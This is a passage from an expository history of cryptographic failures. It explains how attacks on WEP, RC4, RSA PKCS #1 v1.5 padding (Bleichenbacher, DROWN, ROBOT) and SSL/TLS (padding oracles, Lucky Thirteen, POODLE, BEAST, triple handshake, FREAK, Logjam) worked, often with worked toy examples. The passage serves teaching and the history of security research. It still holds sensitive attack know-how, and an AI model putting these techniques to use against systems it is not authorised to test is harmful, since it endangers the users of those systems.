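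Fluhrer and his co-authors call the situation after the fourth step the resolved condition. The pointer i has passed all three entries that determine the first output, so only j can still move them. If j moves at random, the probability that it misses all three is 253/256 at each step and (253/256)^252, or about 5 percent, over the 252 remaining steps. Otherwise the output is close to random and the subtraction gives a wrong answer.

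The attacker therefore counts each packet with a suitable IV as a vote for one value of the first secret byte. Among 60 votes, the right value gets about three on average, and any particular wrong value gets about 0.2. Once the first byte is known, IVs beginning (4, 255) reveal the second in the same way, and the process repeats for each remaining byte. Recovering a 104-bit key takes 13 rounds of voting, one for each byte, while trying every key would take 2^104 attempts.

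Lengthening the key from 40 to 104 bits only raises the number of votes from five to 13. A longer IV helps the attacker, because more of the key is public. With random three-byte IVs, an attacker needs about 1.3 million packets to find 60 suitable ones for a given byte. With the 16-byte IVs proposed for a revised version, WEP2, about 84,000 would be enough.

Fluhrer and his co-authors had not tried their attack on a real network. Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin did, and described the results in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*. They recovered a full key less than a week after deciding to try, including the wait for a $100 wireless card. At first they needed five to six million packets, which they could collect in a few hours. They reduced this to about a million, partly by using every suitable IV and guessing that the key was a typed password, since their cards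 used the typed characters directly as key bytes.

### Five years of patches

Manufacturers fixed each attack separately. Longer keys stopped people from trying all 2^40 keys but did not prevent repeated IVs or forged checksums. After the 2001 attack, manufacturers made cards that skipped the IVs known to be dangerous. Bittau, Handley and Lackey point out in *The Final Nail in WEP's Coffin* that this left fewer IVs to use, so keystreams repeated sooner. A single old card without the filter still endangered everyone else, because the whole network shared its key.

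Attackers then found other dangerous IVs. In 2004 someone using the name KoreK posted a program to an internet forum that combined 17 statistical relations between the key and the keystream. In 2007 Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin published an attack that doesn't need special IVs at all. It uses a relation that gives the right answer with probability of about 1.37/256, barely better than the 1/256 of a blind guess, but it holds for every packet, so filtering was useless. The attack also votes on all the key bytes at once, without waiting to settle the earlier ones. On a fast network it took less than a minute. Beck and Tews (2009), in *Practical Attacks Against WEP and WPA*, give the number of packets each attack needs for an even chance of finding a 104-bit key:

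| Year | Attack | Packets |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir | 4 to 6 million |
| 2004 | KoreK | about 700,000 |
| 2007 | Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2009 | Beck and Tews | about 24,200 |

Some manufacturers had recommended changing the key so often that nobody could collect enough packets to recover it. Bittau and colleagues defeated this defense in 2006 with an attack that doesn't need the key. The first eight bytes of nearly every packet are predictable, so one intercepted packet gives the attacker eight bytes of keystream, enough to encrypt four bytes of data and their checksum. The Wi-Fi standard also lets a sender split a packet into as many as 16 fragments and encrypt each one separately. The attacker can therefore reuse the same eight bytes for every fragment and send 64 bytes of data. The attacker can also send a new address as extra fragments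 in front of someone else's encrypted packet. The access point decrypts the pieces, joins them and forwards the result to the attacker.

Bittau and his co-authors also surveyed 400 networks in London and 2,539 around Seattle. About half used encryption, and of those, 76 percent in London and 85 percent around Seattle still used WEP, although its replacement, WPA, had been available since 2003. Many older cards couldn't run the newer methods, and WEP was the only method every device supported. The researchers also blame the belief that the early attacks were impractical. Replacing WEP in 2000 would have been much easier, because there were far fewer networks.

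### What the designers could have known

All three flaws involved dangers already described publicly before 1997. The designers evidently knew about keystream reuse, since the IV was meant to prevent it, but they made the IV too short and let cards repeat it. The weakness of CRCs against deliberate changes had been in print for 12 years. A 1996 analysis of IPsec had shown that encryption without a message authentication code lets attackers learn about a message's contents from the receiver's reactions.

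The designers have a better excuse for missing the RC4 flaw. In September 1995, *A Class of Weak Keys in the RC4 Stream Cipher* (Roos, 1995) showed that for one key in 256, the first byte of keystream reveals a byte of the key about 14 percent of the time. Roos advised designers to discard the start of the keystream and avoid session keys with simple arithmetic relations between them. Either precaution would have stopped the 2001 attack or made it much harder. When a reader called Roos's report bogus, Wagner (1996) replied that he had confirmed the effect by experiment. Fluhrer and his co-authors credit Wagner with publishing the simplest case of their attack in 1995, using IVs like the one in the example above.

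But these warnings appeared in online discussion groups and concerned a cipher that its owner had never published. Roos's weak keys reduced an ordinary attacker's work by only about five bits. An engineer could reasonably have read his draft and concluded that RC4 was still strong. It took more insight to see that WEP's method of building keys turned a small leak into a complete break.

The web encryption protocol SSL also used RC4 but escaped this attack. It hashed the secret key together with the public values, which left no usable relation between the keys of different sessions, and it continued one keystream from packet to packet. Wi-Fi couldn't easily continue a keystream this way because it loses packets, but it could have hashed its keys. WPA's first version did something similar, using a mixing function that makes every byte of the packet key depend on every byte of the secret key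 and the IV. WPA's designers meant it to run on existing WEP cards, though people often needed new ones, so the old hardware only partly excuses WEP's failure to hash its keys. WPA's first version had its own weaknesses, and in 2009 Beck and Tews could decrypt one short packet and send seven forged ones after 12 to 15 minutes on a network.

Stubblefield and colleagues attribute the RC4 mistake to designers without a strong grounding in cryptography. Borisov and his co-authors think that outside cryptographers would almost certainly have caught many of WEP's flaws if the committee had asked them to review the standard before approving it. The dates support this view. The lecture notes *WEP security* list the first published criticism in March 2000, and attackers could recover keys by the end of the following summer. The flaws lasted three years mainly because few qualified people had looked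 for them.

A reviewer with a list of known attacks could have found WEP's repeated IVs and bad checksum without writing a proof. Trying to write a proof would have exposed an untested assumption about RC4, just as it would have exposed one in the knapsack cipher. WEP relied on RC4's keystreams looking unrelated even when the keys share a secret part and differ only in a public part. RC4 was trusted because it was hard to break under a single random key, and Roos had already warned about related keys.

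### RC4's later biases

RC4 stayed in SSL and its successor, TLS, for many more years, although its keystream isn't quite random even with properly hashed keys. In 2001 Mantin and Shamir showed that the second byte of keystream is 0 about twice as often as it should be. Suppose that after RC4 has scrambled the list, S[2] is 0 and S[1] is a number X other than 2. Producing the first byte moves X to position X. For the second byte, RC4 adds S[2] to j, which leaves j at X because S[2] is 0. The swap then moves the 0 to position X and X to position 2, and the output is the number at position X + 0, which is 0. This happens for about one key in 256, and each of the other keys has about a 1 in 256 chance of giving a 0 anyway.

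A browser may send the same login cookie at the same place in millions of connections, each with a new key. If some keystream values are more likely than others at that place, the cookie's byte XORed with those values appears more often in the ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can work out the cookie by counting. Popov (2015) reported in *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* that the best attacks of this kind needed 2^26 connections, about 67 million, or some 14 billion encryptions of the same text, and judged them close to practical.

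By the standards of provable security, RC4 had already failed in 2001. A security proof for a stream cipher normally assumes that nobody can feasibly distinguish the keystream from random bits, and Mantin and Shamir showed that year how to do so with the second bytes of a few hundred keystreams. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, banned RC4 from the protocol 14 years later, in February 2015.

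## Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on RSA padding and the stronger definition of security

SSL, the web encryption protocol that escaped the attack on WEP's keys, had a weakness in an earlier step, in which the browser encrypted a random secret with the server's RSA key and sent it to the server. Both sides derived their session keys from this secret. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Laboratories found that a server's error messages could reveal it. As with WEP, the attacker used the receiver as an oracle, but this time theorists had already published a definition of security that covered the attack, in 1991.

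### Multiplying a message without reading it

RSA encrypts a message m as c = m^e mod n, where e and n are public. Because (ms)^e = m^e × s^e, anyone can multiply c by s^e and get an encryption of m times s without knowing m.

In the toy election with e = 3 and n = 33, a "no" vote was the number 3, which encrypts to 27. An attacker who multiplies 27 by 2³ gets 216, which is 18 modulo 33. If the attacker can persuade the election office to decrypt 18, the result is 6, and dividing by 2 gives the vote, 3. The office may refuse to decrypt 27 for a stranger, but it has no obvious reason to refuse 18. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) describes a bidder who multiplies a rival's encrypted bid by (9/10)^e and so underbids the rival by 10 percent without reading the bid.

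In practice people padded messages before encrypting them, usually in the format of a standard called PKCS #1, version 1.5. With a 1,024-bit key, the padded message has 128 bytes:

- a byte equal to 0 and a byte equal to 2
- at least eight random bytes, none of them 0
- a 0 byte, which marks the end of the padding
- the message

SSL's secret was 48 bytes long, which left room for 77 random bytes of padding. These kept an eavesdropper from identifying the message by encrypting likely guesses and comparing the results with the ciphertext. The padding didn't remove RSA's multiplicative property, though, and multiplying a padded message usually ruins its format.

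### Narrowing the interval

A server that received a badly padded secret sent back an error message and closed the connection. A k-byte number whose first two bytes are 0 and 2 lies between 2B and 3B, where k is the length of the RSA modulus n in bytes and B = 2^(8(k−2)). An attacker who saw the server accept the padding therefore learned that the decrypted number was in that range.

In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, Bleichenbacher turned this into a way to decrypt any message. The attacker takes an intercepted ciphertext c, sends the server c × s^e for different values of s, and notes which ones it accepts. Each acceptance means that for some whole number r,

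2B ≤ ms − rn < 3B, and so (2B + rn)/s ≤ m < (3B + rn)/s

In a toy version, suppose n is 3,127, B is 100, and the server accepts any number from 200 to 299. The intercepted message is 234, but the attacker knows only that it is in that range.

1. The attacker tries s = 11, 12, 13 and so on. The server rejects them all until s = 28, because 28 × 234 = 6,552, which leaves 298 modulo 3,127. Only r = 2 fits the known range, so m is between 6,454/28 and 6,553/28. That leaves 231, 232, 233 and 234.
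2. The attacker can now choose an s that separates these four. With s = 68, the numbers 233 and 234 would give an acceptable result and the other two would not. The server accepts, so two candidates remain.
3. With s = 148, only 234 would give an acceptable result. The server accepts again, and the attacker has the message after 20 queries.

Attacks on real keys need many more queries because a random number rarely has the right format. About one in 65,536 begins with the right two bytes, and Bleichenbacher assumed that at least 18 percent of those also satisfy the other rules. He estimated that a 1,024-bit key would take about 2^20 queries, or a million. The attacker uses nearly all of them to find the first few acceptances. After that, the attacker can choose queries that are more likely to be accepted, and each halving of the interval takes about 11 queries. In his tests on 512-bit and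 1,024-bit keys, the attack took between 300,000 and two million queries. If the length of n is one bit more than a whole number of bytes, about 2^13 queries are enough, because far more numbers then begin with the right bytes.

Bleichenbacher tested the attack on an oracle he wrote himself, not on a commercial server, but the programmer Hal Finney checked three SSL servers for him. One checked only the padding. Another also checked the message's length and version number but sent a different error for each fault, which still allowed the attack. The third checked everything and revealed nothing an attacker could use. SSL's documentation didn't say clearly which errors a server should report, so each programmer had decided independently.

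### A game with a decryption oracle

Semantic security doesn't rule out an attack like this. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts a 0 as a square and a 1 as y times a square, so multiplying a ciphertext by y flips the encrypted bit. An attacker who could get the receiver to decrypt the altered ciphertext would learn the original bit. The scheme's proof is still correct, because the attacker in the guessing game never sees the receiver decrypt anything.

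Chosen-ciphertext security adds a decryption oracle to that game. The attacker can send the oracle ciphertexts of its choice, and the oracle returns each plaintext or rejects the ciphertext as invalid. The attacker can do this both before picking the two messages and after receiving the target ciphertext, which encrypts one of them, but it may not send the target itself.

Plain RSA does not meet the stronger definition, because an attacker can multiply the target ciphertext by 2^e, submit the result for decryption and halve the answer. PKCS #1 v1.5 also fails, because Bleichenbacher's attack makes only queries that the definition allows and uses just one bit of each answer.

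A designer can't predict which facts about a decrypted message a server will reveal, so the definition uses an oracle that returns the whole plaintext, even though no sensible server decrypts everything that strangers send it. Moni Naor and Moti Yung published the first version of the definition in 1990. It allowed queries only before the attacker saw the target ciphertext, as if the attacker had temporary access to the decryption machine. That version doesn't cover Bleichenbacher's attack, in which every query is a multiple of the target. In 1991, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon extended the definition to allow queries after the attacker sees the target.

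In the same year Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor defined non-malleability, which requires that nobody can turn a ciphertext into the encryption of a related message, such as a bid 10 percent lower. Non-malleability turned out to be equivalent to Rackoff and Simon's definition when the attacker has the full decryption oracle. Dolev, Dwork and Naor also gave a scheme and proved that it met their definition. Shoup estimated that encrypting one short message with it would take trillions of operations and produce gigabytes of ciphertext.

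According to Shoup, people didn't take chosen-ciphertext security seriously because they thought that the attacks were too hard to carry out and that protection was too inefficient. The second reason was fair in 1991. The first was weaker than it looked, because researchers had shown in the 1980s that anyone who can find the last bit of RSA plaintexts can decrypt whole messages. This means that the last bit is hard to find if RSA is hard to break, but also that a server leaking one bit per query could leak everything. Bleichenbacher found a bit that servers did leak, and an attack efficient enough to use it.

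### OAEP and the gap in its proof

A practical replacement for the padding had existed since 1994, two years before SSL 3.0. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway's Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP) works as follows:

1. The sender appends a fixed number of 0 bits to the message and picks a random string r.
2. The sender hashes r into a mask and XORs it with the extended message. The result is s.
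3. The sender hashes s and XORs the result with r. This gives t.
4. The sender joins s and t and encrypts them with RSA.

The receiver hashes s to recover r from t, then hashes r to unmask the message, and accepts the message only if the 0 bits are all still 0. If an attacker multiplies the ciphertext, both s and t change unpredictably. With 128 of these bits, the altered ciphertext would pass the check about once in 2^128 tries.

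Bellare and Rogaway's proof used the random oracle model, which replaces each hash function with a truly random function that everyone must query. No real hash function behaves this way, so the proof is only heuristic evidence about the real scheme. They argued that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without querying the functions on its r and s. A program that records the attacker's queries could therefore answer the decryption requests without the private key, so the attacker would learn nothing new from the answers.

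RSA's standard adopted OAEP in 1998, after Bleichenbacher's attack. Three years later, Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* pointed out a gap in OAEP's 1994 security proof. The proof relied on a program that decrypts ciphertexts by watching the attacker's hash queries, but the system, not the attacker, makes the queries for the target ciphertext. If an attacker could work out the target's s and t, the two parts of the padded message, they could flip some message bits in s and adjust t to keep the random value r the same. This would give a valid ciphertext for the altered message, but the program couldn't decrypt it because the attacker had never queried r. The 1994 proof therefore covered only lunchtime attacks, in which the attacker can request decryptions only before seeing the target.

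Bellare and Rogaway had designed OAEP to work with any function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Shoup showed that no standard kind of proof could establish that OAEP is secure with every such function, because some might let an attacker make the change to s and t. He also proposed OAEP+, which replaces the 0 bits with a hash of the message and r, and proved it secure in the random oracle model.

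OAEP with RSA is secure in that model anyway, though "essentially by accident, rather than by design", as Shoup wrote. He proved it for e = 3, and others soon extended the result to every e. An attacker must query the target's s to learn anything about the message. With RSA, a program that finds s can recover the whole padded number by repeating the attack on a multiple of the ciphertext, so the property that Bleichenbacher exploited helps to prove OAEP secure. But the proof is loose, because the program it builds to break RSA is much slower than the attacker it starts from. Boldyreva notes in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the proof therefore guarantees little security at practical key sizes.

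Nobody broke RSA-OAEP through the gap, but in 2001 James Manger broke careless implementations of it. OAEP makes the padded number one byte shorter than n, so its first byte should be 0. Some programs reported a wrong first byte differently from other faults, or sooner, which told an attacker whether the number was below a known limit. The attacker could then decrypt a message with about as many queries as n has bits, roughly a thousand for a 1,024-bit key. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, class this as a side-channel attack, one that uses information outside the security model. These programs revealed why they rejected a ciphertext, while the oracle in the definition rejects invalid ciphertexts without giving a reason.

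### Cramer and Shoup's scheme

In *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (1998), Cramer and Shoup avoided the random oracle model. They started from ElGamal encryption, which works in a group, here a set of numbers whose products modulo a prime are also in the set. The receiver publishes g and h = g^z and keeps z secret. To send a message m, the sender picks a random r and transmits g^r and h^r × m. The receiver raises the first number to the power z, which gives h^r, and divides the second number by it to recover m. This is semantically secure if nobody given g^x and g^y can tell g^(xy) from a random member of the group, an assumption called decisional Diffie–Hellman. But multiplying the second number by g also multiplies the message by g, so ElGamal doesn't have chosen-ciphertext security.

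Cramer and Shoup's sender uses two public bases and transmits u₁ = g₁^r, u₂ = g₂^r and e = h^r × m, followed by a check value v. The receiver has four more secret numbers, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, and publishes c = g₁^x₁ × g₂^x₂ and d = g₁^y₁ × g₂^y₂. The sender hashes u₁, u₂ and e to get a number α and computes v = c^r × d^(rα). The receiver accepts only if

u₁^(x₁ + αy₁) × u₂^(x₂ + αy₂) = v

An honest sender can compute v from public values because u₁ and u₂ have the same exponent. If the exponents differ, the right v depends on the receiver's secret numbers in a way that c and d don't reveal. All q members of the group are equally likely to be the right v, so a guess passes with probability 1/q. The oracle therefore rejects practically all such ciphertexts, and its answers to ciphertexts with matching exponents reveal nothing about the secret key beyond what the public key does. The hash ties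 v to one ciphertext, so an attacker can't reuse v with an altered e.

The scheme takes about twice the time and space of ElGamal. Encryption is noticeably slower than with RSA, but Shoup estimated that decryption, which matters more to a busy server, takes about as long as with RSA. The security proof needs only the Diffie–Hellman assumption and a good hash function, so by 1998 encryption that met the full definition was practical.

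### Twenty-five years of patches

SSL's designers adopted neither scheme. They kept the old padding and told servers to hide the error. When a server finds bad padding, it makes up a random secret and carries on. The connection fails later because the two sides' keys don't match. This works if an attacker can't tell the made-up secret from a real one.

In 2003 Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa found a new oracle in servers that revealed whether the version number inside the secret was right. By 2012 Bardou and others had reduced the number of queries needed for the original attack to as few as 3,800.

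Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, used the countermeasure as an oracle. A server running SSL 2, a protocol version from the mid-1990s, replied immediately with a message encrypted under the secret it had just received, and in export mode only 40 bits of that secret were hidden. An attacker could find those bits by trial and then send the same ciphertext again. If both replies used the same secret, the padding was valid, because the server made up a new secret each time the padding was invalid. With 40,000 connections and $440 of rented computing, Aviram and colleagues could decrypt one of about 1,000 recorded connections in under eight hours, even though those connections used a modern version of TLS. The attack worked because many owners used the same RSA key for old and new servers, and 33 percent of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable.

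A year later, Böck, Somorovsky and Young reported in *The ROBOT Attack* that small variations on the 1998 attack still worked against 27 of the 100 most popular domains. Some servers sent the same error for good and bad padding, but then timed out, reset the connection or sent the error again in only one of the two cases. The researchers proved the attack worked by using it to sign a message with Facebook's private key. They called their methods very straightforward, which suggests that nobody had checked these servers properly in 19 years.

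The attack in Kario's *Everlasting ROBOT* (2023) needed only measurements of how long decryption takes. In M2Crypto, a Python library, decryption took about 155 microseconds, and the time varied by about 0.6 microseconds depending on the padding. That was enough to decrypt a message in nine hours on an ordinary laptop, though the attacking program ran on the same machine as the library. In another library, GnuTLS, the leak came from a line of code that wrote debugging messages. In OpenSSL and Mozilla's NSS, it came from arithmetic routines that drop leading zeros and so handle small numbers slightly faster. OAEP uses the same routines, so it can leak as well. Red Hat's page on Kario's attack, *The Marvin Attack*, lists dozens of affected products, with new entries for Java and Ruby in 2025. Red Hat had no evidence that anyone had used the attack before its disclosure.

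Compatibility explains much of this history. A server's owner can change its error messages without any change to browsers, but a new padding format works only when browsers support it too, and the server has to keep accepting the old one until the old browsers are gone. DROWN shows that adding a safer option doesn't protect a key that an older system still uses. Each patch also stopped the attack that had prompted it, so replacing the padding never looked urgent. By 2017 compatibility was a weak reason for web servers to keep RSA encryption, since the network company Cloudflare told Böck and his co-authors that only about one percent of its connections still used it. It was an even weaker reason for JSON Web Tokens, a login format created long after 1998, to include the old padding.

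The patches were also harder to get right than the replacement would have been. With OAEP, a server can safely report that a ciphertext is invalid, as long as it doesn't reveal which check failed. The old padding requires the server and every program that handles the result to hide whether the padding was valid, even in debugging messages. The TLS standard's instructions for doing this grew longer with each version until TLS 1.3 dropped RSA encryption of the secret in 2018.

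## SSL and TLS: sound parts combined without a theory of combination

The RSA padding that Bleichenbacher attacked was only one part of SSL. Netscape developed the protocol in the mid-1990s, and the Internet Engineering Task Force took it over and renamed it TLS (Transport Layer Security) in 1999. Most of its ciphers, message authentication codes (MACs) and signatures were sound on their own, but many of the worst attacks exploited how the designers had combined them.

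### What the protocol does

A connection begins with a handshake:

1. The browser lists the protocol versions and ciphers it supports. The server picks from the list and sends a certificate, a signed statement of which public key belongs to the website.
2. The two sides agree on a secret. The browser can encrypt one with the server's RSA key, or they can use Diffie–Hellman, in which one side sends g^x, the other sends g^y, and both compute g^(xy) modulo a prime.
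3. Both sides derive keys from the secret. Each then sends a MAC of the whole handshake, so that the other can detect tampering.

After that, the record protocol cuts the data into records and protects each one with encryption and a MAC. With a block cipher, SSL used cipher block chaining (CBC), which XORs each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. If E encrypts a block and D decrypts one, then

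C₂ = E(P₂ ⊕ C₁), and so P₂ = D(C₂) ⊕ C₁

The initialization vector (IV) stands in for the missing ciphertext block before the first one.

### Three ways to combine encryption with a MAC

The three main internet security protocols of the 1990s each combined encryption and a MAC differently.

| Protocol | What the sender transmits | Secure with every sound cipher and MAC? |
|---|---|---|
| SSL | encryption of the message and its tag | no |
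| IPsec | encryption of the message, plus a tag of the ciphertext | yes |
| SSH | encryption of the message, plus a tag of the message | no |

Mihir Bellare and Chanathip Namprempre compared the three orders of encrypting and computing a MAC in 2000. *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, by Rogaway, Shrimpton and Namprempre, summarizes the main result, which is that encrypting first and then computing the MAC always works if the encryption withstands chosen-plaintext attacks and nobody can forge the MAC. The receiver rejects an altered ciphertext before decrypting it, so decryption cannot leak anything. SSH's order has an obvious weakness, because a MAC only has to prevent forgery, so its tag may reveal something about the message.

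The flaw in SSL's order is less obvious. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, constructed a cipher that writes each 0 as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then XORs the result with a one-time pad. By itself this cipher has perfect secrecy. But suppose an attacker flips both bits of one pair in the ciphertext. If the pair stood for 1, it still does, because 01 has become 10 or the reverse, and the tag inside the encryption is still correct. If the pair stood for 0, it is now 11, which is invalid. The receiver accepts the altered message only if the bit was 1, so the attacker learns the bit from the receiver's reaction. A MAC computed on the ciphertext would have made the receiver reject the altered message in either case.

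Nobody used that cipher, and Krawczyk also proved that SSL's order is secure with CBC or with a stream cipher. He concluded that implementations at the time were safe. But his proof differed from SSL in two ways that real attacks exploited: it left out the padding that fills the last CBC block, and it assumed a fresh random IV for every record.

### Vaudenay's padding oracle

TLS pads with one byte equal to 0, or two bytes equal to 1, or three bytes equal to 2, and so on. The sender adds the padding after computing the MAC, so the receiver has to decrypt a record and remove the padding before it can check the tag. TLS 1.0 defined one error for bad padding and another for a bad tag.

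In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), Vaudenay showed how to decrypt messages by learning only whether padding was valid. Suppose an attacker has intercepted the ciphertext blocks C₁ and C₂ and wants the last byte of the plaintext block P₂. That byte is 83, the code for the letter S, and C₁ ends in 42. The last byte of D(C₂) is therefore 83 ⊕ 42 = 121, but the attacker doesn't know this yet.

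1. The attacker makes up a block R that ends in 0 and sends R followed by C₂. The receiver computes D(C₂) ⊕ R, which ends in 121, and reports bad padding.
2. The attacker tries again with R ending in 1, 2, 3 and so on. When R ends in 121, the result ends in 0, which is valid padding. The receiver now reports a bad tag instead.
3. The attacker concludes that D(C₂) ends in 121, and computes 121 ⊕ 42 = 83.

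This takes at most 256 tries and 128 on average. Occasionally a different value passes because the block happens to end in two 1s. The attacker can detect this by changing the second-last byte and trying again. To get the next byte, the attacker makes R end in 120, so that the result ends in 1, and varies the byte before it until the receiver finds two 1s. An eight-byte block takes about 1,024 tries.

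In TLS, any such error ended the connection and discarded the keys, so an attacker got only one guess per connection. The error message was also encrypted. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, sent padding errors unencrypted and kept the connection open, so the full attack applied to it. SSH padded its messages before computing the MAC, so it was safe from this attack when it used its MAC, even though the order in which it combined encryption and the MAC is insecure in general.

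Brice Canvel and colleagues got around both of TLS's protections in 2003. Email programs reconnect every few minutes and send the same password each time, so the attacker gets a new guess with each connection. OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, skipped the MAC check when the padding was bad, so it sent that error sooner. *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), a collection of notes by the OpenSSL developer Bodo Möller, records that the library was changed to compute a MAC even when the padding was bad.

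### Lucky Thirteen

That repair left it unclear which bytes the MAC should cover when the padding is invalid, since the receiver then can't tell where the message ends. TLS 1.1, from 2006, recommended treating the record as if it had no padding, and acknowledged that this left a small timing difference, "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in 2013 in *Lucky Thirteen*. TLS computes its MAC with a hash function that processes data in 64-byte steps. After an initial step for the key, the function can process up to 55 bytes in one step but needs two for 56. A forged record might have 64 bytes of plaintext and a 20-byte tag. The MAC also covers 13 bytes of header, which gave the attack its name.

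- With bad padding, the receiver hashes 64 − 20 + 13 = 57 bytes.
- With one byte of valid padding, it hashes 56.
- With two bytes of valid padding, it hashes 55, which saves a step.

The step takes a few hundred processor cycles. An attacker on the same local network can detect the difference by averaging many measurements. The attacker needed about 2^23 connections, or eight million, to find the right two bytes among 65,536 possibilities and then the rest of the block. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that an attacker who used a malicious script in the victim's browser to open connections and position the text could recover each byte of a login cookie with about 2^13 connections, or 8,000.

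In 2011, Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton published the first security proof for TLS encryption to include the padding. The proof assumed that decryption doesn't reveal why a record failed, and Lucky Thirteen showed that real implementations broke this assumption even when they followed the standard's advice. Another group had independently noticed the timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

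Koblitz and Menezes describe this history as a cycle in which researchers prove a model secure, attackers exploit a detail the model left out, and designers change the protocol and the model. They are right about the cycle, but encrypting before computing the MAC would have avoided all of these padding attacks, and theorists had proved that order sound before Vaudenay published. The standard kept the old order for compatibility. Hiding the timing difference was so delicate that OpenSSL's repair for Lucky Thirteen introduced a new padding oracle, which OpenSSL had to fix in 2016.

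### POODLE

SSL 3.0, from 1996, had a worse version of the padding problem. Every padding byte except the last could be arbitrary, so the receiver could not check those bytes. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed how to use this to steal cookies.

The attacker's script makes the browser send requests of a chosen length, so that the last 16-byte block is all padding and one unknown byte of the cookie falls at the end of an earlier block. The attacker then replaces the last block with a copy of that earlier block. The server accepts the record if the copy decrypts to a block ending in 15, the value for a full block of padding. This happens about once in 256 requests, and the attacker can then compute the cookie byte by XORing 15 with two known ciphertext bytes.

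Möller had described the flaw in November 2003 and noted that an attacker couldn't easily force two modern programs to use SSL 3.0, because the handshake protected the choice of version. But browser makers had found that some faulty servers failed when offered a new version, so they programmed browsers to retry with older versions. An attacker could block the newer handshakes until the browser tried SSL 3.0. The retries were outside the protocol, so a proof about the handshake's choice of version would not have covered them.

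### BEAST

Krawczyk assumed a random IV, but SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of one record as the IV for the next, and an eavesdropper has already seen that block.

Suppose an attacker guesses that an earlier plaintext block, P₅, was x. Let V be the next IV. The attacker gets the browser to encrypt the block x ⊕ C₄ ⊕ V. CBC XORs this block with V, so the two Vs cancel and the cipher encrypts x ⊕ C₄. If the guess is right, this is the same input that produced C₅, so C₅ appears again in the ciphertext.

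Wei Dai described this attack on SSH in a February 2002 message, *an attack against SSH2 protocol*, and credited the underlying observation to Rogaway's comments on IPsec in *Problems with Proposed IP Cryptography* (1995). Within days Möller pointed out that TLS had the same flaw. In May 2002 OpenSSL began sending an empty record before each real one, which made the IV for the real data unpredictable. Some programs, notably Internet Explorer, rejected empty records, so by July OpenSSL had to let users turn the feature off. TLS 1.1 gave every record its own random IV in 2006, but few websites adopted it.

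Guessing a whole block is usually impractical, but *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas* (Duong and Rizzo, 2011), the paper behind the BEAST attack, shows how to guess one byte at a time. The attacker lengthens the web address in a request, which shifts the cookie until a block contains only one unknown byte. Finding that byte takes at most 256 guesses, and the attacker then shortens the address by one character to get the next. In 2004 and 2006, Gregory Bard had already described how to attack browsers through this flaw. Duong and Rizzo think people ignored him because he had no working exploit. The demonstration that got browser makers to act came sixteen years after Rogaway's comments.

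### Failures in the handshake

In their survey of 17 years of SSL attacks, Meyer and Schwenk (2013) put attacks on the handshake in a separate category. These attacks misled one side about whom it was talking to or what the two sides had agreed on, without needing to decrypt records.

TLS let a client and server run a new handshake inside an existing connection, for example when the server required the user to log in with a certificate. In 2009 Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa found that nothing tied the new handshake to the old one. An attacker could connect to a bank, send the beginning of a request, and then pass along a victim's handshake as if it were a renegotiation. The bank's server would join the attacker's text to the victim's and treat the result as the victim's request. The fix added the MACs that had ended the previous handshake to each renegotiation, so both sides could check that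 they had taken part in the same previous handshake.

The triple handshake attack of 2014, by Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, defeated this repair. It starts when a victim connects to a website the attacker runs:

1. The attacker opens a second connection to the real target and copies the victim's random values and secret into it. Both connections now have the same master secret, although they involve different certificates.
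2. The attacker has both sides resume their sessions. Resumption is a shortened handshake that leaves out certificates, so its messages, and the MACs at the end, are identical on the two connections.
3. The target asks for a renegotiation with a client certificate. The attacker forwards the messages, the repair's check succeeds because the MACs match, and the victim logs in to the target on a connection that the attacker began.

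Florian Giesen and colleagues had proved in 2013 that the 2009 repair worked, but their proof covered only full handshakes, not resumption. Each feature was reasonable by itself, and the attack needed all three. The remedy was to compute the master secret from the whole handshake, including the certificate, so that two different connections could no longer share the same secret.

The 2015 attacks FREAK and Logjam exploited the 512-bit export-grade keys of the 1990s, which many servers still supported. In FREAK, the browser requests ordinary RSA, and the attacker changes the request to export RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which the browser should reject because it didn't request one. Bugs in several major TLS libraries caused them to accept it anyway. Factoring such a key cost about $100 in rented computing, and many servers used the same key for days or longer.

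Logjam did the same to Diffie–Hellman without relying on a bug. The server signed its Diffie–Hellman numbers but not the name of the cipher it had chosen, so a browser couldn't tell that the server was responding to a request for an export cipher. Most of the affected servers used one of two primes. After about a week of computation on one prime, David Adrian and colleagues could break each connection that used it in roughly a minute.

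The MAC at the end of the handshake was supposed to detect tampering with the earlier messages. But its key came from the secret the two sides had exchanged, so an attacker who broke a weak exchange quickly enough could also forge the MAC. A connection was therefore only as strong as the weakest option both sides would accept.

### How TLS 1.3 was made

Researchers analyzed earlier versions of TLS after their release. For TLS 1.3, the working group published 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018 and invited researchers to attack them or prove them secure before it finalized the standard.

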